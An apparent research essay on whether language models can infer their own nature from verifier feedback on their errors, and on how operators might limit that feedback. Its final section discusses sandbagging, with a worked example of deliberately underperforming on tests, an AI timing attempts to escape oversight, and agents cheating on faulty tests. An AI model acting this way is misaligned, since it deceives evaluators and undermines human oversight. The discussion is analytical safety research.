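An operator can tell a solver its token limit. A solver that has been told nothing can learn about itself only from its record of wrong sums, failed programs and answers that stopped mid-line. It might count its errors and conclude that it fails at long multiplication. The conclusion that it is a language model with a fixed context window goes further, because it explains the failures and also predicts new ones, such as being unable to read all of a very long document at once.

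To infer from its mistakes what kind of system it is, a solver has to know which kinds of system make which mistakes. For example, failing at long multiplication is good evidence that the solver isn't a pocket calculator, but much weaker evidence that it isn't a person.

### One record, two solvers

Suppose a solver considers two possibilities, that it is a language model (*L*) or a person answering in writing (*H*), and gives the first a 10 per cent chance. Its record has two notable features. It often gets long multiplication wrong (*E*₁), and its longest answers all break off after the same number of word fragments (*E*₂). If neither feature makes the other more likely once the kind of system is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

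$$\frac{P(L \mid E_1,E_2)}{P(H \mid E_1,E_2)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid L)}{P(E_1 \mid H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid L)}{P(E_2 \mid H)}.$$

The next example compares a solver that knows how language models fail with one that knows only that they exist. All the numbers are invented.

| | Knows how language models fail | Knows only that they exist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the multiplication errors, if a model / if a person | 90% / 30% (ratio 3) | 33% / 30% (ratio 1.1) |
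| Chance of the identical cutoffs, if a model / if a person | 40% / 1% (ratio 40) | 1.5% / 1% (ratio 1.5) |
| Odds of being a language model, before | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |
| Odds of being a language model, after | 120 to 9 | 1.65 to 9 |
| Probability of being a language model, after | 93% | 15% |

The same record raises the informed solver's probability from 10 to 93 per cent, but the other solver's only to 15. Most of the informed solver's change comes from the cutoffs, since the multiplication errors alone would raise its probability to just 25 per cent. A solver with no concept of a language model gives no probability to being one, so it would have to invent the concept before any evidence could support the idea.

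The solver must also have access to the record. Its answer ends at the cutoff, so it can find out about the cutoff only if a later prompt includes the unfinished text or a note about what happened, or if training has left some trace in the weights.

### Facts that no training example states

Training can leave such traces. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five famous cities code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 noisy distances and directions from each city to known places at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a code name stood for, with none of the distances in the prompt, the models named the right one 56 per cent of the time. They also gave the right local food an average probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

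The distances only determine a location on the globe. The models could identify it as Paris and describe the food there because their training data included text about Paris. An error record might likewise reveal a profile that only a solver familiar with language models could name.

In another of the team's tasks, which is closer to learning a success rate, models learned to predict single flips of biased coins. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that does so 80 per cent of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90 per cent confidence. When asked for the bias, the models often gave the wrong answer. But models trained on the 80 per cent coin gave "80 per cent" a higher probability, and the difference was enough to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A frequency that appears only across many separate examples can therefore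 affect a model's later answers.

GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when it had up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than when it was trained on the examples, although the team did not let it reason before answering. Current models that reason first might do much better. In the contract experiment, also run without extended reasoning, models likewise learned little from results in the context.

Unlike these examples, a solver's errors come without a code name. In a version of the test without names, each training example applied one of two hidden functions to a few numbers. The models later identified the pair of functions more often than chance, but still not often. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that they built special training sets for their tests, whereas realistic data contains many irrelevant documents.

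### Habits that models can describe

Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can infer facts about itself in this way. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned models to make risky choices, then asked the models to describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. The answer was "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another case, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that it wrote insecure code. Nobody had trained the models to describe these habits.

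Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the work with open models. They also used another of Betley and colleagues' tests, a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word without using it. The table shows how often the models' answers reflected the trained habit. The small fine-tune changed a single layer in the simplest possible way.

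| Trained habit | Model | Large fine-tune | Small fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 82% | 85% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 66% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | 68% | 56% |

Adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations worked about as well as the small fine-tune, which allows a simpler explanation than self-observation. A push towards risk could make a model both choose the risky lottery and answer "risk" when asked for one word about its preferences. The effect was also narrow. The push that produced risky choices led to the right answers about insecure code only 18 to 22 per cent of the time, and the reverse worked even less well. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest the models may be adopting a persona for each setting instead of developing a unified self-awareness.

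*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that is harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge of how AI systems behave.

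But training had strengthened all these habits, whereas training on a verifier's verdicts makes wrong answers less likely. Such training may teach a solver to use a calculator for long sums, and the solver might be able to report that habit and work out the weakness behind it. None of these experiments tested whether a model can describe an error that training has been suppressing.

### From behaviour to a name

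*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a model can infer an identity from a pattern of behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies fitted one of the three descriptions, and asked the model for its name.

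The model called itself Pangolin 49 per cent of the time before seeing any replies, and at least 84 per cent of the time after one or more replies in German. Evidence that multiplies the odds by about five and a half would produce a rise from 49 to 84 per cent. Models that had not read the descriptions never worked out the names, just as the record in the Bayesian example is of little use without background knowledge.

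The inference failed for the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini failed at it altogether. Albatross is the most relevant failure because its mistakes are part of what defines it. To recognise itself as Albatross, the model would have had to notice that its earlier answers were wrong, and nothing in the conversation indicated that they were. A verifier would have flagged the errors, but the experiment didn't include one.

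Strengthening a behaviour through training did not reliably strengthen the identification either. Over seven rounds of fine-tuning towards Axolotl's style, GPT-4o at first named itself Axolotl more often, but the rate mostly fell after the second round. By the sixth, it was lower than before training, although the model's replies had become much more like Axolotl's. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting the descriptions.

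### How much do models know about what they are?

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this kind of knowledge. *AwarenessBench* reuses several of its tasks. In one, a model is given plans for persuading someone and has to choose the one it could carry out, such as sending thoughtful messages instead of relying on charm and beauty. In others, it has to recognise its own writing or judge whether its answer will be part of a test.

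Across 18 models, the newest from 2025, scores on the first of these tasks averaged 62 per cent above random guessing, one of the smallest gains in the benchmark. The median model beat the human participants on only one of the shared tasks, judging the stage of use. These scores measure a model's knowledge, but not whether it learned any of it from its mistakes.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether a model's description of itself is about that model in particular. They ran twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, through nine sets of tests, measuring, for example, how often each model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. Then they had the models predict how these rates would vary across situations. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and behaviour.

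| Information available | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, a different model given the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, asked about AI agents in general |

A record of its own behaviour helped a model predict itself, but another model made better use of the same record, so there was again no sign of privileged access. The larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves instead of AI agents in general. When they had only a description of the situation, this change in the question lowered their predictions of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points.

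One of the nine tests measured accuracy by exam subject. About 96 per cent of the reliably measurable variation in that test was shared with other models, so a record of failures by subject is poor evidence about which model a solver is. It could still be good evidence that the solver is a language model, provided that people and other kinds of system struggle with different subjects than language models do.

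### Does feedback add anything to what models have read?

An ordinary assistant probably can't learn much about what kind of system it is from feedback on its errors, because it is already almost certain. Suppose a solver is 99.9 per cent sure that it is a language model. The record in the earlier example would still multiply its odds by 120, but this would raise the probability only to 99.999 per cent.

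That certainty does not come from pretraining alone. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced statements that models make about themselves through the training of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers used for fine-tuning. Training on those dialogues made the models speak as an AI by default. Much of this self-description disappeared when Šekrst removed the formatting that marks each speaker's turn. So although pretraining text can include information about language models, a model may need training on text written for an assistant before it speaks as an AI.

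Steven Byrnes argues in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person view. For example, a system might learn from the news that an AI project is running on a certain supercomputer in Mexico without ever concluding that the project is "me". A commenter replied that systems trained to predict the world could well become self-aware, because knowing that you affect the world helps you predict it. Verifier feedback might let a solver connect third-person information to itself, since the feedback is about something the solver has just written.

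Feedback could also correct false beliefs that a solver formed from its training text. That text describes earlier systems, so a new solver might believe it is bad at arithmetic because older models were. A run of accepted arithmetic answers would be evidence against that. A solver may therefore learn more from feedback about how it differs from other language models than about whether it is one.

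### A solver that has never read about language models

If a solver had no such text, its errors and cutoffs might become its main evidence of what it is. No published experiment appears to have tested this, although several teams have built models that would make a test possible.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Some later material got through the filters, and the model learned about the United Nations. The team also used Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, which may have taught it to write somewhat like a modern assistant. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, limited modern influence more strictly by allowing the answers in their fine-tuning data to use only words from a historical source passage and a short list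 of function words.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers a closer comparison. Its filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents for mentioning AI or hostile non-human intelligences, and the researchers replaced them with other documents from the same collection. This produced two training sets of equal size, one with the usual amount of text about AI and one with very little.

The post *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?* reports that Talkie answered this question from a user by saying it was a man born in Virginia in 1856 who had studied law but never practised. This is weak evidence of what the model takes itself to be, because the question invited a human answer. Even modern training doesn't always prevent such answers. When Šekrst asked a small fine-tuned assistant to write its own diary, it described an ordinary human day.

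Talkie can already do a little of a solver's work. Given some example programs, it wrote a function to undo a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. An experimenter could give some copies of such a model a record of their own errors and cutoffs, give other copies a record of a person's errors on the same tasks, and ask both groups what sort of thing produced the work. The experimenter could then add a page explaining how language models work and ask again. If the Bayesian example is right, the two groups should give similar answers before reading the page and very different ones afterwards. If the copies with their own record described a text-producing machine before reading the page, they would have reached that idea through feedback, not from anything they had read.

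## Can feedback be limited so that a solver learns less about itself?

To keep a solver from learning about itself from its mistakes, an operator can change what the verifier sends back. The verifier could send coarser messages, such as a bare rejection instead of a critique, add random noise, or delay or withhold its verdicts. Each of these measures also removes information that would help the solver with its task, so it is worth using only if it reduces the solver's ability only slightly relative to the self-knowledge it prevents.

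Most of the theory comes from statistics, where the problem is slightly different. An analyst who tests many ideas on the same data will eventually find one that fits by chance. So statisticians looked for ways to answer an analyst's questions while revealing as little of the data as possible.

### What a limit on messages guarantees

However long a solver thinks about a message, it cannot get more information out of it than the message contains. Let *X* be the source (say, the solver's pattern of errors), *Y* the verifier's message about it, and *Z* whatever the solver derives from *Y* alone. Then

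$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where *I* is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. This rule is called the data processing inequality. If a solver writes ten pages of reflection on a one-bit verdict, the reflection still contains at most one bit from the verifier.

The limits for single messages add up over repeated rounds. A verifier that chooses among *F* messages can produce *Fⁿ* different sequences in *n* rounds, so the whole exchange carries at most

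$$n \log_2 F$$

bits. Ten verdicts carry at most 10 bits, and ten of the hundred-token critiques considered earlier at most 16,600. The limit holds even if the solver designs each attempt to get as much as possible out of the verifier.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use the same count to bound the chance that repeated questions mislead an analyst. Suppose that each conclusion the analyst might test has a one-in-a-million chance of looking right by accident. Ten yes-or-no answers can come out in 1,024 ways, each of which could lead the analyst to a different conclusion, so the chance of being misled is at most about one in a thousand. Twenty answers can come out in more than a million ways, which puts the bound above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

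The limit doesn't cover much of a solver's self-knowledge. The analyst can learn about the hidden data only by asking, but a solver can also learn about itself by rereading its own work or running its own programs. Nor does the limit measure how much each bit matters, and a single bit could reveal to a solver that it is being tested.

### Coarser messages

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much less models improve when messages are coarser. They gave five models 30 tasks that required specialist knowledge and graded each answer against a list of requirements. Of the requirements a model missed at first, they counted how many it met in its best later attempt.

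| What the model saw after a failure | Missed requirements it later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the fact that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Replacing the best critique with a bare verdict reduced the number of repairs by more than half. But the useful part of that critique described the grading criteria, which are facts about the task and the verifier rather than the solver. A solver can still estimate its success rate from verdicts, so cutting feedback down to pass or fail can remove most of the help without removing this simplest kind of self-knowledge. It does hide which errors the solver tends to make.

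Strong solvers can infer some of what the message leaves out. On two sets of Python tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more with bare verdicts than with fresh attempts. Yen and colleagues attribute this gain to its ability to reason about why its code had failed. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, verdicts changed the result by at most 3.3 points. Sonnet's gain is consistent with the data processing inequality because the model combined the verdict with its own program and its knowledge of Python. The gain suggests that coarser messages hide least from the most capable solvers.

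*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a form of coarse feedback for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on hidden test data. With ordinary scores, an entrant can improve its result without knowing anything about the problem. It can submit random guesses, keep the ones that score above 50 per cent, and combine those by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, a thousand random submissions would be enough to reach a score of about 61 per cent, but the entrant would still score 50 per cent on new data.

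The Ladder prevents this by reporting only clear improvements. It stores the lowest error rate published so far, *R*, and has a fixed step size, *η*. If a new submission's error rate is below *R* − *η*, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of *η*, publishes it and stores it as the new *R*. Otherwise, it publishes *R* again. For example, if *R* is 20 per cent and *η* is one percentage point, an entrant whose submission has an error rate of 19.4 per cent sees "20 per cent", and so does one whose submission has 35 per cent. An entrant whose submission has 18.7 per cent sees "19 per cent".

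Because an error rate can't fall below zero, there can be only about 1/*η* improvements. To describe the whole exchange, one need only list when they happened and what the new values were. For *k* submissions, this takes at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log_2\frac{4k}{\eta}$$

bits. With a step of one point, that is about 1,900 bits for a thousand submissions and 2,900 for a million. The competition company Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places, which could carry about 16,600 bits over a thousand submissions and 16.6 million over a million.

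Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the Ladder's reply to a single bit, which showed only whether a new model had beaten the agent's best one so far. They tested this with research agents built on Claude Opus that developed machine-learning models for eight datasets. On all eight, these agents did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the replies up to the last improvement could carry only about 24 bits of information.

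One bit of feedback was enough here but nearly useless on Yen and colleagues' specialist tasks, probably because of what other information the solver had. The research agents had the training data, and many of their choices had effects large enough to show up in one bit of feedback. The models in the specialist tasks didn't know some of the grading criteria and couldn't work them out from a rejection.

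Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to hide the test set while publishing each entrant's ability accurately, which is nearly the opposite of limiting self-knowledge. A solver that read its Ladder score would learn its best result. Preventing overfitting can even improve a solver's view of itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that used the same 20 examples both to propose changes to itself and to check them. Its gain on those examples reached 24.44 points. On 100 other examples, the gain peaked at 5.06 points after the first round, and by the tenth round the system was 2.15 points worse than at the start. A solver that judged itself by the reused examples would have greatly overestimated its improvement.

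The counting argument still applies, and so does the evidence that a solver can sometimes do without detailed scores. The one-bit version also hides the solver's absolute level, although the solver can count how often its ideas bring an improvement.

### Added noise

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout adds noise to its answers. A holdout is a set of data that an analyst puts aside for testing. Here the analyst has the training data in full but can question the holdout only through an algorithm, for instance about a model's accuracy. The algorithm works in three steps:

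1. It compares the model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold of, say, one percentage point (which the algorithm varies slightly at random), it returns the training figure, which the analyst could have calculated anyway.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

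Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on the training data. If it scores 89.6 on the holdout, the analyst will probably see 90. If it scores 80, the analyst might see 80.3, and the budget shrinks by one.

The noise provides differential privacy, which means that replacing any one example in the holdout changes the probability of any set of replies by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller ε means better protection. The values of ε add up over the rounds, so the algorithm needs a budget. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of times the analyst can overfit grows only with the square of that size.

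This kind of noise hides single examples but leaves averages largely intact, and a success rate is an average. Adding noise to a solver's verdicts has the same weakness. If the operator reverses a quarter of the verdicts at random, a solver that succeeds 30 per cent of the time sees 40 per cent of its answers accepted. If it knows the reversal rate, it can correct this figure, as it could for any verifier with known error rates. It needs at least four times as many verdicts to reach the same precision as without noise, so the noise slows its learning but doesn't prevent it. A solver that doesn't know about the noise will believe its success rate is 40 per cent.

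The noise does a lot of harm when the solver relies on verdicts to repair its work, because it would try to fix a quarter of its correct programs and leave a quarter of its wrong ones alone. If the operator used the true verdicts to decide when to stop and showed the solver only the noisy ones, the solver could infer the truth from whether the operator asked it to continue. Noise does less harm in training, where random errors mostly slow progress.

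### Delay

Competition organisers also delay feedback. According to Blum and Hardt, Kaggle limited how often teams could submit, and ranked the final entries on a separate part of the test data after the competition had closed. Delay helps because an analyst can overfit only by reacting to results. For one algorithm that Blum and Hardt discuss, the error grows at most in proportion to √*r*, where *r* is the number of times the analyst can react. If 50 submissions are scored in five batches of ten instead of one at a time, this bound on the error falls by a factor of about 3.2.

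Delaying verdicts prevents the solver from using the verdict on one attempt to improve the next, which is usually the purpose of feedback. It does not reduce the total amount of information, because the solver still gets every verdict in the end. If the solver's context ends before the verdicts arrive, delaying them has the same effect as withholding them, unless someone saves them in a lesson memory or trains the solver on them.

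Limits on the number of verdicts also fail if copies of a solver share their results. If ten copies receive ten verdicts each and write them to a shared memory, every copy can read a hundred verdicts about the same model. The copies resemble multiple accounts held by one leaderboard entrant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of such accounts.

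### Withholding every rejection

In the extreme case, the solver never receives a verdict at all. Suppose it has no memory between attempts and solves a task 20 per cent of the time. An outside program collects 20 answers, and a verifier that makes no mistakes picks out a correct one if there is any. If the attempts are independent, the pair succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-0.2)^{20} \approx 0.988.$$

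The solver alone fails four times in five, while the solver and verifier together fail about once in 87 tasks. No rejection enters the solver's context, so it receives no information from the verifier. The operator can work out the solver's success rate from the log, but the solver cannot.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows what happens when they change, always with 20 samples per task or step.

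| Situation | Chance that the pair succeeds |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 20% chance | 98.8% |
| Half the tasks have a 39% chance per attempt and half have 1% | 59% |
| The solver always solves one task in five and never solves the others | 20% |
| The verifier also accepts one wrong answer in twenty, and the program submits the first accepted answer | 83% |
| The task has ten steps, each with a 20% chance, and the verifier checks only the finished work | 0.0002% |
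| The same ten steps, with the verifier choosing from 20 samples at each step | 89% |

The first three rows have the same average success rate and differ only in the spread of difficulty. In practice the spread is usually wide. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of failing a single mathematics problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average over many problems falls much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates account for most of the remaining failures.

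*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that, for many distributions of difficulty, the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts eventually falls in proportion to *k*<sup>−α</sup>. When more tasks are nearly impossible, α is smaller, so the share falls more slowly. If α is one quarter, halving the unsolved share takes 16 times as many attempts. If every task instead has a 20 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, halving the share takes only about three additional attempts.

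Real results fall far below what the simple formula gives. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of a set of real software issues with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. If all the issues had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. GPT-4 solved 44 per cent of Stechly and colleagues' graph-colouring puzzles with 25 attempts at each, while the formula gives almost 99 per cent.

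Attempts at a single task can also be too similar. A model that always chooses its most likely next token writes the same answer 20 times, so the extra attempts add nothing. More randomness makes the answers differ, but a model that nearly always misreads the task the same way still has only a tiny chance of success.

Long tasks are hard because every step has to go right. Checking each step restores most of the lost success, but it takes up to 200 samples and requires a verifier that can judge unfinished work. It also gives the solver some feedback, since the solver has to read the accepted steps to write the next one.

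An operator can sometimes pass on what worked without passing on the record of what failed. Bertran and colleagues had a separate agent compress each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens, then gave a fresh agent only this summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent's model beat the original or came within 5 per cent of it. Without a summary, fresh agents only matched the first model the original agent had built. The summary let the fresh agent benefit from a long search without reading about the failures. The summaries could be this short because they referred to standard techniques the agent already knew. An obscure bug might need a much longer summary.

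### What still gets through

A solver can learn that its answer was rejected by being asked again. In Yen and colleagues' tests, the prompt numbered each attempt, and the loop stopped at the first success. A solver that reads "attempt 4 of 5" in such a loop can infer that the first three attempts failed. To prevent this, the operator could remove the number and give the solver no memory of earlier requests. If the solver remembers them, the operator could collect all 20 answers even when an early one passes. In the example with a 20 per cent success rate, this takes about four times as many samples as stopping at the first success.

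A solver can also learn from its own answers. If it reads five of its answers to a question with only one correct answer, and all five differ, it can tell without a verifier that at least four are wrong. Agreement is less informative, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. Stechly and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer each puzzle 15 times and submit its most common answer, which never changed the success rate by more than two points. But many of these puzzles have several correct solutions, which splits the vote.

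An agent that can act in an environment gets feedback from that environment as well as from the verifier. When Zhao and colleagues withheld the verifier's output, their agents could still see execution errors and the effects of their actions. To hide this feedback from a coding agent, the operator would have to stop it from running its own code.

If the operator later trains the solver on the accepted answers, the verifier's choices affect the solver's weights, even if no feedback appears in its context. For each task, the verifier chooses one of 20 samples or none, which conveys at most 4.4 bits, so 10,000 tasks could supply up to 44,000 bits. The accepted answers would also be misleading, because they include only successes, and a solver that estimated its success rate from them would conclude that it always passes.

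Trainers can limit how much of a critique reaches the weights. Tayal and colleagues rank training methods by how much of the critique they preserve, from training on its full text to reducing the judgement to a single number. Some early work trained models only on the revised answers, without the critiques. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) objects that a single number captures far less information than a critique does. Losing that information might help an operator limit the solver's self-knowledge, but it also removes advice about the task. Even training on a single number can fit the solver's behaviour to its weaknesses, for example by teaching it to use a calculator.

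### Should a solver know its limits?

Researchers disagree about whether limiting self-knowledge is a good aim, and Barkan and colleagues present both sides. They argue that an agent carrying out a cyberattack is more dangerous if it can predict which actions will fail, since a failed action may get it detected. The same ability would help an AI that was trying to acquire resources or escape oversight, because it could wait until it was likely to succeed.

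Self-knowledge would also help a model sandbag, or deliberately score below its true ability on a test. Suppose a model can solve half of the questions but believes it can solve 80 per cent, and wants to score 40 per cent. It tries on half of the questions and fails the rest on purpose. It then scores only 25 per cent, which testers may notice is suspiciously low. Barkan and colleagues conclude that overconfidence currently limits several such risks, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

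The same overconfidence is also a reason to let a solver learn about itself. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, GPT-4.1 made almost no profit because it kept accepting work it could not do. Hiding a solver's failures from it would make such errors harder to correct, and a solver that misjudges its chances can still do damage in a failed attempt.

It is hard to remove only the dangerous part of a solver's self-knowledge. A solver has to know which tasks it will fail in order to decline the right ones, and it needs the same knowledge to choose a target or fake a test score. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far to trust the solver and its users. Better self-knowledge makes a solver safer if it reliably pursues its users' legitimate aims, but if the solver or a user has harmful aims, it makes the solver more effective at pursuing them.

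One argument for withholding verdicts does not depend on this dispute. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) reports that letting agents resubmit after seeing their failures modestly increased both honest successes and cheating on faulty tests.

### Keeping the estimate in a separate module

One compromise is to have a separate module estimate the solver's reliability. The solver proposes answers, and the module uses the record of verdicts to decide whether to submit an answer, ask for another or hand the task to a person. This should lose little accuracy, because other models given a solver's record predict its success about as well as the solver does.

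*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that partly limits feedback. A coordinating program divides the test cases into visible and hidden ones. The agents that propose improvements learn about their failures on the visible cases, but they never see the hidden cases or the failures on them. The coordinator extracts only the pass rate from the hidden cases. With 81 visible and 19 hidden cases, one round of improvements raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones. The coordinator's estimate can be poor when there are few hidden cases. Smaller tests had only four to eight, so a single case could change the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

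Separation has a drawback even when the module's estimate is good, because a solver that doesn't know it tends to skip boundary cases can't decide to check them. The module could tell the solver to check them, but that instruction would be feedback about the solver's weakness. If the module instead adds the same instruction to every task, the solver learns less about itself. The earlier robot-arm experiment suggests that fixed advice can sometimes work as well as advice matched to the error.

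The arrangement also protects only against a solver with aims of its own, which would lack the record it needs to judge its chances. A person who wanted to misuse the system would control both the solver and the module, and could read the module's estimate directly.
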